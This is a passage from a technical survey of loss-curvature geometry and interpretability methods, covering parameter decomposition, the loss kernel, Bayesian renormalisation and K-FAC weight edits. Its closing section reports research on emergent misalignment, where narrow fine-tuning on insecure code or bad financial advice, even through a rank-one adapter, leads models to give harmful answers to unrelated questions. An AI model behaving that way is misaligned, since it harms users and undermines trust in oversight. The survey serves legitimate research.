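| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1.00, 0.01) |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | (0.85, 0.53) |
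| 1.01 | 1.00 | −0.01 | (0.85, −0.53) |

When the stiffnesses are far apart, the eigenvector lines up almost perfectly with the first mechanism. When they differ by 1%, a coupling of the same size mixes the two mechanisms heavily, and changing the sign of the coupling turns the eigenvector by 63 degrees. A different data sample could easily change the sign.

Real spectra have much smaller gaps. If a decade contains 1,500 eigenvalues evenly spaced on a log scale, neighbours differ by about 0.15%. In the language model's power-law tail, neighbours near the 100,000th eigenvalue differ by about 0.001%. A group of eigenvectors can still span a stable subspace if a clear gap separates its eigenvalues from the rest, but the individual eigenvectors in it may have no stable meaning.

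Sloppy directions, which physicists also call soft modes, rarely correspond to individual parts either, as Bialek pointed out for genetic networks. In the language model, the eigenvectors in the tail were spread across all types of layer, so an investigator can't tell from them which component to remove.

The Fisher matrix also averages over inputs. If a mechanism affects only one input in 10,000, it contributes 10,000 times less to the average than if it affected all inputs equally. The directions behind a rare but well-defined skill can therefore be among the sloppiest. To find such a skill, an investigator needs to know which directions matter for each input.

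### Methods that do not rely on eigenvectors

Several groups still use the fact that a network tolerates some weight changes better than others, but they do not treat eigenvectors as mechanisms. They start from the premise that the details of one set of weights may be arbitrary, because many other sets compute the same function.

The same problem affects a network's internal signals. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their responses to different inputs. One way is to add neurons that respond to the inputs but have no effect on the output. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and others proposed removing this freedom to change a network without changing its function, called degeneracy,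 before looking for the network's parts.

#### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for those parts in the weights. Early versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one pattern in the incoming signals and writes one pattern to the output. The pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training then favours decompositions that meet two conditions:

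- Each token needs as few pieces as possible.
- The output stays almost the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

The requirement about combinations matters because two pieces might cancel each other. Removing either alone would then change the output, even though removing both would not, so VPD has to count both as needed.

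Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text. In one attention layer, for example, a piece that responds to linking verbs such as "is" works with another to detect phrases such as "it is". Pieces often span several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would miss the computation the heads share. The team also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed its predictions about emotions in a predictable way.

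The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A search for the most damaging removals produced a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, so the "unneeded" pieces cannot safely be removed in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable.

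The full list of pieces is also not clearly shorter than the list of weights. Each piece is made of two patterns that together contain 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so about 10,000 pieces take between 15 million and 38 million numbers. The model has about 28 million weights outside its vocabulary layers. The description is clearly shorter when it explains one token at a time, because 205 pieces take less than a million numbers.

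#### The loss kernel

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) instead ask which inputs depend on the same weights. They draw random weights near the trained ones with Langevin sampling, as in estimates of the learning coefficient, and record the loss on each input for every draw. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs across the draws. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the network probably processes the inputs in similar ways.

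For small changes, the kernel is approximately

K(z, z′) ≈ gᵀCg′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the losses on inputs z and z′, and C is the covariance of the sampled weights. The draws move further along sloppy directions than along stiff ones, so the kernel gives more weight to gradients along the sloppy ones. It does not require anyone to interpret a single eigenvector.

Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. A map based on the kernel separated the two tasks and placed division problems whose answer is zero in their own small group. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, as theory predicts for mechanisms that use separate weights. But the two tasks used separate input symbols, which probably made them easier to tell apart. The team also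 had not independently established how the model solved either task.

They then applied the kernel to 10,000 photographs and Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The resulting groups largely matched WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Animals were separate from objects and divided into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. This structure was absent before training, and broad groups appeared before finer ones. The groups show which inputs the network treats alike, but finding the computation behind each group takes further work.

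#### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities apply a similar idea to a network's components. They measure how a component's behaviour under Langevin sampling responds to a small change in the data, such as giving one kind of text more weight. Ji and colleagues cite Baker and others (2026), who used susceptibilities to interpret small language models, and Gordon and others (2026), who used them to find clusters in language models. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. Interventions are needed to confirm what each candidate does.

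### Does singular geometry force the Fourier solution?

Modular addition is a cleaner test of whether geometry matches mechanism, because researchers already know an algorithm that trained networks use for it. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Levine poses an open problem about a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them and squares the sum.

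In the known solution, each neuron uses a single frequency ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. It computes

(cos(ωa + α) + cos(ωb + β))²

where the phases α and β differ between neurons. As *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) points out, squaring is what makes this solution simple. The square contains the product 2 cos(ωa + α) cos(ωb + β), which equals

cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β)

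The first term depends on the sum a + b. The network can combine neurons with the same frequency but different phases to cancel the unwanted terms and give each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)). It then adds these scores over the frequencies from k = 1 to (p − 1)/2. With p = 5, the total is 2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 2.5 turns these totals into 1 and 0.

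Other weights may fit all the examples just as well without giving each neuron a single frequency. Levine asks whether the single-frequency solutions are geometrically special. The question concerns the exact solutions with the smallest local learning coefficient in a fixed ball in weight space that contains a single-frequency solution. Does every neuron that contributes to these solutions use a single frequency? The simplest nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

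A proof for modular addition would link a low learning coefficient to a mechanism that people can read from the weights. It would not show whether gradient descent finds these solutions for the same reason as Bayesian learning, which is what singular learning theory describes. The link does not hold in general, because Lau and colleagues' lookup table has a low coefficient but no short description. A counterexample in modular addition would show that the link can fail even in a standard test case for interpretability.

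Training alone might explain the single frequencies, without the learning coefficient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism that starts from the random initial weights. But training does not always lead to a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a neuron that stops learning with its signal spread evenly over all frequencies. With p = 97, no frequency accounts for more than about 2% of the signal. The failure also occurs for a range of nearby starting weights.

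Researchers also disagree about how many algorithms networks learn for modular addition. Earlier work distinguished a "Clock" circuit from a "Pizza" circuit, but *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that they are two versions of the same mechanism.

Knowing a network's algorithm is not enough to determine all of the network's geometry. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines how a one-layer transformer maps its inputs to an internal signal when it runs the Fourier algorithm. The map stretches some directions more than others and reverses orientation in places, and the trigonometric formula does not specify either of these details.

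## Can coarse-graining simplify a trained network?

Physicists usually explain a large system by coarse-graining it and looking for a few quantities that predict the remaining behavior, rather than by interpreting its eigenvectors one at a time. If coarse-graining worked for a trained network, researchers could describe what the network does without matching every stiff direction to a mechanism.

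### What a coarse-grained theory needs

The model of hopping particles shows what would have to be true:

- There is a scale, which in that model is the number of steps between observations.
- A rule determines which details to discard. Fine features of the density's shape go first, because they fade fastest.
- The reduced description predicts well without the discarded part. The diffusion constant gives the spread of the particles whatever the skew.
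- Different starting details lead to the same reduced description. Hops within a square and hops within a triangle can share one diffusion constant.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, set out similar requirements for networks. They add that a coarse-graining scheme must specify which behaviours it preserves and how much error it allows, and must bound the effect of the discarded parts on those behaviours. It should also preserve locality. In most physical systems each part interacts mainly with its neighbours, and the coarser parts should too.

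### Bayesian renormalisation

A network's weights have no length or time scale, so *Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) takes the scale for coarse-graining from the Fisher matrix. In Bayesian learning, each observation narrows the range of plausible parameter values. After N observations, the uncertainty along an eigenvector with Fisher eigenvalue λ is about 1/√(Nλ). The method reverses this process by discarding observations, which widens the uncertainty again.

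| Observations | Uncertainty if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.01 | If λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose that before seeing any data, we thought each parameter combination was uncertain by about 1. A million observations reduce this uncertainty in all three directions. With 10,000, the data no longer usefully constrain the third direction, and with 100 they constrain only the first. We can drop an unconstrained direction because we can't distinguish models that differ only along it. The amount of data therefore sets the scale of the coarse-graining, and as the data shrink, we drop the sloppiest directions first.

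*The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (Berman and Klinger, 2022) shows that the equation for Bayesian updating, run in reverse, has the same form as an equation of the renormalisation group. The Fisher matrix provides the energy scale.

The version that Berman and colleagues tried on a network is much simpler:

1. Train the network and compute the diagonal of its Fisher matrix, which has one entry per weight.
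2. Choose a cutoff Λ.
3. Set every weight whose entry is at or below Λ to zero.
4. Measure the loss, raise Λ and repeat.

Their network was an autoencoder that compressed the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 20 numbers and then reconstructed the image from them. They pruned only the 15,680 weights of the compressing half. The reconstructions were still good after they had removed more than half of those weights, and up to that point this rule did better than removing weights at random or removing the smallest ones. The Fisher entries had a large gap near 0.1. Soon after the cutoff passed this gap, the rule's loss rose above the loss from removing the smallest weights.

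Berman and colleagues regard the weights below the gap as the truly sloppy ones, but a clean gap is easy to mistake for sloppiness. The gap makes the cutoff easy to choose here, whereas the tail of the language model's spectrum has no gap at which to cut. Some of the weights may also be unimportant simply because images of digits are mostly blank around the edges.

They attribute the rising loss to the removal of weights that matter. This does not explain why removing the same number of small weights did less damage. A likely reason is that a Fisher entry F measures the effect of a small change, while deleting a weight w changes it by its full size, which raises the loss by roughly ½Fw². By this estimate, deleting a weight of 2 with an entry of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2, and deleting a weight of 0.1 with an entry of 1 raises it by only 0.005. The Fisher rule deletes the first weight before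 the second because its entry is smaller.

### Networks as field theories

*Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) connects the method to field theory, which physicists use for quantities that vary across space. Copies of a network trained from different random starts compute slightly different functions, and a field theory can describe the distribution of these functions. For infinitely wide networks trained under suitable conditions, the distribution is Gaussian, so its mean and covariance describe it completely. Howard and colleagues derived how both change as the cutoff rises, assuming that training changes only the last layer.

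In one special case, a network with a single hidden layer of cosine units, the covariance has the form of a textbook field with mass m:

Σ(p) = Cσ²(Λ) / (p² + m²)

Here p is the frequency of a ripple across the space of inputs, C is a constant, and σ²(Λ) is the effective variance of the last layer's weights at cutoff Λ. Howard and colleagues show that one can absorb the change in σ² into a new mass and a new upper limit on frequency, as in a standard renormalisation calculation.

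In this case, the formula's covariance depends on p in the same way at every cutoff, so coarse-graining rescales the outputs without removing fine ripples before broad ones. Under the calculation's assumptions, the average output is also zero for every input, so we can't use this case to tell whether a learned function survives coarse-graining.

In a more direct numerical test, Howard and colleagues trained a collection of ReLU networks, each with about 2,000 units in its last hidden layer, to reproduce a quadratic function of two inputs from 200 examples. They then replaced the weights below a cutoff with fresh random values. As the cutoff increased, the average loss hardly changed until a critical point, although many weights had been replaced by then. Beyond that point, the loss and the spread of the outputs rose sharply.

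In both experiments, a network could lose many weights and still perform well on a small task. Neither experiment tested whether different starting details lead to the same reduced description. Howard and colleagues computed Fisher entries separately for each network, and compared losses and outputs but not which weights survived.

The same cutoff on Fisher entries could remove different weights from two networks that compute the same function, because the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used changes the Fisher entries of a ReLU unit's weights but not the network's predictions.

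Looking only at the diagonal can also hide sloppiness altogether. For the two decaying exponentials, the diagonal entries are similar in size, so both rates look stiff, even though one eigenvalue is about 360 times the other. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors would be more meaningful, but they use the diagonal because finding eigenvectors takes a lot of computation. They argue that the diagonal is a good substitute when most off-diagonal entries are zero.

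### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

One can also coarse-grain a network's internal states instead of its weights. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, ask which n neurons of a hidden layer best preserve the information in its activity. Their method, from September 2026, uses neither labels nor gradients:

1. Run all the inputs through the network and record whether each hidden neuron's output is positive or negative. Every input gives a pattern of signs.
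2. Count how often each pattern φ occurs, which gives its frequency p(φ).
3. Keep n neurons and ignore the rest, so that patterns which differ only in the ignored neurons merge.
4. Estimate the original frequencies by sharing each merged group's total equally among its patterns. Call the result p̄(φ).
5. Compute the mapping entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖p̄), and look for the n neurons that make it smallest.

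Suppose that ignoring one neuron merges two patterns with frequencies of 30% and 10%. The estimate gives each 20%, and the pair adds 0.052 to the mapping entropy. If both patterns already had a frequency of 20%, merging them would add nothing, even if one represented "cat" and the other "dog". The method therefore preserves differences in how often patterns occur, which may not be the differences that matter for the task.

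Mele and colleagues first tested the method on networks where they knew the right answer. A "student" network with 10 hidden neurons imitated a "teacher" with two. When they built the student from exact copies of the teacher's neurons, the best pair of student neurons contained one copy of each teacher neuron. With 25 student neurons and five teacher neurons, the best set of five also contained one copy of each.

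In trained students, the copies were only approximate, and the smallest selections that represented all the teacher's neurons equally had 4 and 15 neurons. Although the students imitated their teachers closely, small differences between copies doubled or tripled the size of the description. A method based on sloppiness would be designed to discard such differences.

The second test was a network with 30 hidden neurons that sorted signals into two classes by how far their correlations extended. Half of its neurons were localised, responding to a small stretch of the signal, and half were oscillating, responding to a pattern of alternating signs across it. Either half alone could separate the classes. Late in training, the method kept mostly localised neurons when it could keep only a few, but almost exclusively oscillating ones when it could keep ten or more. In physics, a coarser description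 usually follows from a finer one by discarding more detail, but here the smallest descriptions used different neurons from the larger ones.

The selected neurons preserved some of the network's ability. On the signal task, selections of 8 or 12 neurons usually gave higher accuracy than random selections of the same size, but with 22 neurons there was almost no difference. Mele and colleagues had to readjust the output threshold after pruning, since accuracy otherwise fell to about 50%. In a network that told handwritten 1s from 7s, selections of about 3 to 12 of the 30 neurons were also clearly better than most random ones. But random selection is a weak baseline, and Mele and colleagues leave comparisons with methods that use labels or gradients to future work.

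They also suggest applying the method to transformers, but it would need changes first. There are 155 million ways to choose 15 neurons out of 30. In a layer with thousands of neurons, almost every input would produce its own pattern, so counting patterns would reveal little.

### Manifold boundaries in neural networks

The manifold boundary method produces a simpler formula, which would be more useful than a list of surviving weights. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, briefly applies it to a single artificial neuron with two inputs:

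y = tanh(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃)

At an edge of this model's manifold, all three weights go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. If the sum in brackets is 0.5, the output is 0.46, and multiplying every weight by ten raises it to 0.9999. In the limit, the output is 1 on one side of a line and −1 on the other. The reduced model is a perceptron, which needs only two parameters to place the line. It keeps the neuron's classification of each input but loses the strength of the response.

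Transtrum argues that repeating this step in a larger network would give a combination of perceptrons, but does not try it on a trained network. Little other published work seems to apply the method to neural networks.

The method would be hard to use on a network of realistic size. Each round removes one parameter, so reducing ResNet20 from 270,000 weights to 1,000 would take about 269,000 rounds. Someone often has to work out the limiting formula by hand. The geodesic equation also uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which does not exist when an eigenvalue is zero. There may also be no nearby edge, because only a network's training manifold is known to be thin.

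### The programme for scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed a research programme to bring these ideas together. They distinguish coarse-graining that happens inside a network from coarse-graining that researchers apply to it afterwards.

Their clearest example of the first kind is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The noise level works as a scale because only the overall composition is visible at high noise levels, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls.

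The sparse autoencoder is an example of the second kind. It rewrites a network's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing.

The programme's main goal is a guarantee called separation of scales: if the coarse description stays fixed, changing the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a stated amount. This guarantee would limit how much dangerous behaviour could depend on details that nobody inspects.

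So far the programme has produced arguments and a survey of earlier work, but not this guarantee for a trained network. Greenspan and colleagues leave its two main products to future work: a toy model of how features combine across scales, and a general tool for real networks. They expect guarantees to come first in toy models and warn that those guarantees may weaken in realistic ones.

Even a valid bound from the Fisher matrix may not be enough to guarantee safety, because it limits only the average change in predictions across inputs. If the largest discarded eigenvalue is 0.001, a step of length 1 within the discarded directions changes the predictions by an average divergence of at most 0.0005, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. But a divergence of 5 on one input in 10,000, and none on the others, gives the same average. The network could respond completely differently to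 those rare inputs without breaking the bound, so a safety guarantee would have to cover them explicitly.

### Who chooses the scale?

The distance between spins is part of a magnet, but researchers have to choose how to order the details of a network. They could order them by eigenvalue, by layer, by noise level or by the length of text over which a feature stays the same. "Nearby" could mean neighbouring words, or inputs that the network treats alike.

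The behaviours that a reduced network preserves depend on how we rank its directions. We will discard a rare skill early if we rank directions by their effect on ordinary web text, but keep it if we rank them by their effect on examples of that skill. Transtrum makes this choice an explicit first step, in which the modeller picks the "quantities of interest", and notes that even then the reduced model is not unique.

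Proponents reply that relevance depends on the chosen scale in physics too. Berman and colleagues argue that the basic scale is always how well we can tell models apart, and that energy works as a scale in physics because it limits what experiments can detect. Greenspan and colleagues add that many different ways of coarse-graining a physical system lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice need not be perfect. They expect researchers to find a network's natural scale by experiment, and think it will probably combine several of the candidates.

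Letting the purpose determine what counts as relevant is reasonable, but the claim that different choices will agree is less certain. In physics, such agreement usually comes from fixed points, which are theories that stay the same under further coarse-graining and that many detailed models approach. Greenspan and colleagues concede that networks may not have fixed points. Mao and colleagues found that the predictions of networks with different architectures follow similar paths during training, but this does not provide a shared reduced model.

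Even in physics, a poor choice of which variables to hide can complicate a theory. Hiding every second spin of the two-dimensional Ising model gives an exact theory of the remaining spins, but that theory has long-range interactions. Dropping those interactions makes the theory local again but no longer exact.

Greenspan and colleagues say that a coarse-graining scheme might fail because, among other reasons, it uses the wrong scale, a badly placed cutoff or a poor measure of relevance. This helps with diagnosis, but it also means that no single failure can show that a network has no good scale. A fairer test would fix the scale, the cutoff, the measure of relevance and the behaviour to preserve in advance, then apply them to networks trained from different starting weights. The reduced descriptions should then agree with one another and correctly predict the effects of intervening on the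 original networks.

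## Why do some behaviours have compact descriptions and others not?

The directions behind a rare skill can be sloppy on ordinary text and stiff on examples of that skill. This suggests why some behaviours have short descriptions. If many inputs rely on the same few stiff directions, describing those directions explains the behaviour on all of those inputs. If each input relies on its own sloppy direction, a full description has to list every direction. On this proposal, a general skill such as logical reasoning would have a compact description, but a store of unrelated facts would not.

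### How averaging hides a fact

The Fisher matrix is an average over inputs, so we can split it by kind of input:

F = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + p₃F₃ + …

Here pₖ is the share of inputs that belong to kind k, and Fₖ is the Fisher matrix computed from those inputs alone.

Suppose a network has one direction that matters for every input, with a curvature (Fisher eigenvalue) of 1. It also stores 1,000 facts. Each fact has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, with a curvature of 100 on inputs about that fact and zero on all other inputs.

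| Direction | Curvature where it matters | Share of inputs | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | All | 1 |
| One fact | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The same fact, if it were more common | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

A step of length 0.3 along a fact's direction changes the predictions by a divergence of 4.5 on that fact but only 0.0045 on average. A step of the same length along the shared direction changes them by 0.045 on every input. The fact's direction is therefore sloppy on average but very stiff for its own fact.

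For a single fact, Fₖ has one dominant direction, so recall of that fact has a compact description, and only the whole collection of facts needs a long list. The last row of the table shows a weakness of the proposal, which is that a common fact can be stiffer than the shared direction even though it is no more general than a rare fact.

### Removing low-curvature components from a language model

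In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. They deleted low-curvature parts of the weights and measured which abilities remained.

To rank the parts, they used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the Fisher matrix of each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices:

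F ≈ G ⊗ A

A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the weight matrix. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, A and G together have about 137 million entries, while the exact Fisher matrix has about 2 × 10¹⁵. Each eigenvector of the approximation combines an eigenvector of A, which is an input pattern, with an eigenvector of G, which is an output pattern. Its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

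The edit had three steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute A and G.
2. Rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern.
3. Rank the pieces by curvature, keep the stiffest until they hold 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32.

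| Ability | Share of original performance kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, from 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page, from 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, from 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% | Passages of training text, from 99.9% to 3.4% |

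The two TriviaQA rows are the most informative comparison, because they differ mainly in whether the model can read the answer or has to retrieve it from its weights. In mathematics, the edit seems to damage the calculation. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, the edited model kept only 40% of its original score.

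Accuracy fell more on rarer kinds of fact. Across 26 factual relations, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and orders relations by how readily that model formed a linear representation of them.

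Earlier studies linked memorised examples to high curvature, which seems to contradict these results. Merullo and colleagues explain that those studies measured curvature for one example at a time, while K-FAC averages over many. The average dilutes each example's sharp directions, as it did the facts in the worked example. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but they can't, because no example contributes a negative amount to the Fisher matrix.

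K-FAC exaggerates this dilution because it averages the input and output sides separately. Suppose one input in a thousand is about a particular fact, and the fact's input and output patterns occur only in those inputs. If the curvature on those inputs is 100, the true average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, but K-FAC gives 100 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001. It gives the same value to every pairing of one fact's input pattern with another fact's output pattern, although these pairings have no effect. With 1,000 facts, only 1,000 of the million possible pairings matter. The edit therefore removes rare behaviours sooner than a ranking by true curvature would.

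### Does curvature explain the pattern?

Merullo and colleagues also tried singular-value truncation, which doesn't use curvature or need any data. It ranks the pieces of a weight matrix by how strongly each one amplifies its input, and deletes the weakest. A third method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to find individual weights to remove.

| Method | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
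|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Truncation suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC while editing only layer 21 and doing slightly less harm to other text. The fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence for the curvature explanation. The two rankings may largely agree, as Merullo and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this directly. Recitation may also just be easy to disrupt, because the test on training text requires 48 consecutive correct tokens. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would recite only 3% of the passages.

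Other results favour curvature. In a smaller OLMo-2 model with a billion weights, the K-FAC edit left 28% of the quotations intact and truncation left 40%, at similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. Both methods cut its recall of the wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%, but K-FAC raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, and truncation raised it to 67.8%. However, the corrupted-label experiment in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* showed no such separation between corrupted and clean examples.

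The order of abilities is better evidence than recitation alone. With BalancedSubnet, multi-step arithmetic fell only from 29.2% to 27.2%, so recitation can be suppressed with little damage to calculation. But Merullo and colleagues did not report how truncation affects reasoning, facts and mathematics. If truncation produced the same order, curvature would not be needed to explain it.

The order also depends on how each test is scored. Boolean expressions have two possible values, so random guessing would score 50%. That is 65% of the original model's score, about the same share as the edited model kept on GSM8K. The team also chose the layers and the 60% threshold partly by how well they suppressed recitation, which helps explain why recitation comes last.

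*CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses K-FAC to confine new edits to low-curvature directions, so that they do not damage a model's existing abilities. The results on OLMo-2 suggest that such edits could still harm arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, which may depend on those directions.

### Two simpler explanations

The editing study measured how fragile each ability is, and a fragile ability can still have a short description. Addition was among the most fragile abilities, but researchers have proposed fairly compact accounts of it in other language models. Nobody has a short account of how OLMo-2 does logical reasoning, although that ability survived the edit.

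The lack of a compact description for facts can be explained without geometry. If 1,000 unrelated questions each have 1,000 equally likely answers, the list of correct answers takes about 10,000 bits, however a network stores it. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, but one rule generates them all. Shared structure in a task could therefore produce both a short description and shared stiff directions, without either causing the other.

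Frequency is the other alternative explanation. A common behaviour has a larger weight pₖ in the average, which raises the curvature of its directions. It also comes up more often during training, which could make it more robust. This would explain why common facts survived the edit better than rare ones, even though a list of common facts is no shorter than a list of rare ones. To rule out frequency, researchers would need to compare a rule and a list that appear equally often in the training data.

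### Is arithmetic a bag of heuristics or a rotation?

Arithmetic has a simple rule, but a network might not use it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and recorded how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

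In the circuit's middle and late feed-forward blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular digits. Each rule is weak, but several together can pick out an answer. For instance, "between 150 and 165" and "ends in 8" leave only 158.

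Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics of this kind. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems they applied to. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

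*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more unified account, based partly on the same models. It reports that the internal signal for a number a is close to a combination of nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair acts like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. To add b, the model turns each hand further by the angle for b. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, attention heads bring the two numbers together, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the signal for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

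Interventions support this account. At some layers, replacing GPT-J's internal signal with the nine-function fit for a + b preserved the answer better than replacing it with a general-purpose 27-dimensional summary. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two patterns. The fit also worked less well in Llama3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

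The two accounts overlap. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b also acts as a heuristic, because it favours answers with the same last digit. A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 favours a range of answers. The accounts differ on whether a common rule connects the neurons, and periodic signals alone aren't enough to settle this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds such signals in the number representations of every language model it examines. It also finds that whether a linear classifier can separate groups of numbers in those representations depends on the data, architecture, tokeniser and training algorithm.

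The two accounts are also closer in length than the words "bag" and "algorithm" suggest. For each operation in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues list 3,200 neurons, most with one or more rules. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. They described each neuron by a formula with 27 fitted numbers, about 124,000 numbers in all, and these formulas achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Both accounts are long, though far shorter than the list of weights.

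The fragility of arithmetic in OLMo-2 is consistent with either many narrow heuristics or one shared mechanism. If each heuristic applies to only a few problems, its direction has low average curvature. But if all arithmetic uses a single rotation with a curvature of 100 on those inputs, and arithmetic makes up one input in a thousand, the average curvature is also low, at 0.1. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open, and say that the low-curvature directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure".

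### A broad change from a rank-one update

Fine-tuning can produce a large change in behaviour that has a very short description. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, "down to single rank-1 adapters".

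A rank-one adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds one trainable piece to it:

W′ = W + s baᵀ

This piece reads one pattern, a, and writes one pattern, b, with strength s. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the full matrix.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training a model with 14 billion weights and one such adapter on risky financial advice. But the results were sensitive to details of the data. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to restore the model and protect it against further bad training. The good answers were longer than the bad ones, though, and once the team matched their lengths, it could misalign the restored model again. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training to the onset of misalignment. The team saw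 such a turn too, but the model's answers did not change at that point.

Such a small change may have broad effects because the network already contains most of what the new behaviour needs. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using adapters of different ranks. A higher-rank adapter builds its change to the weights from more pieces.

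| Training method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
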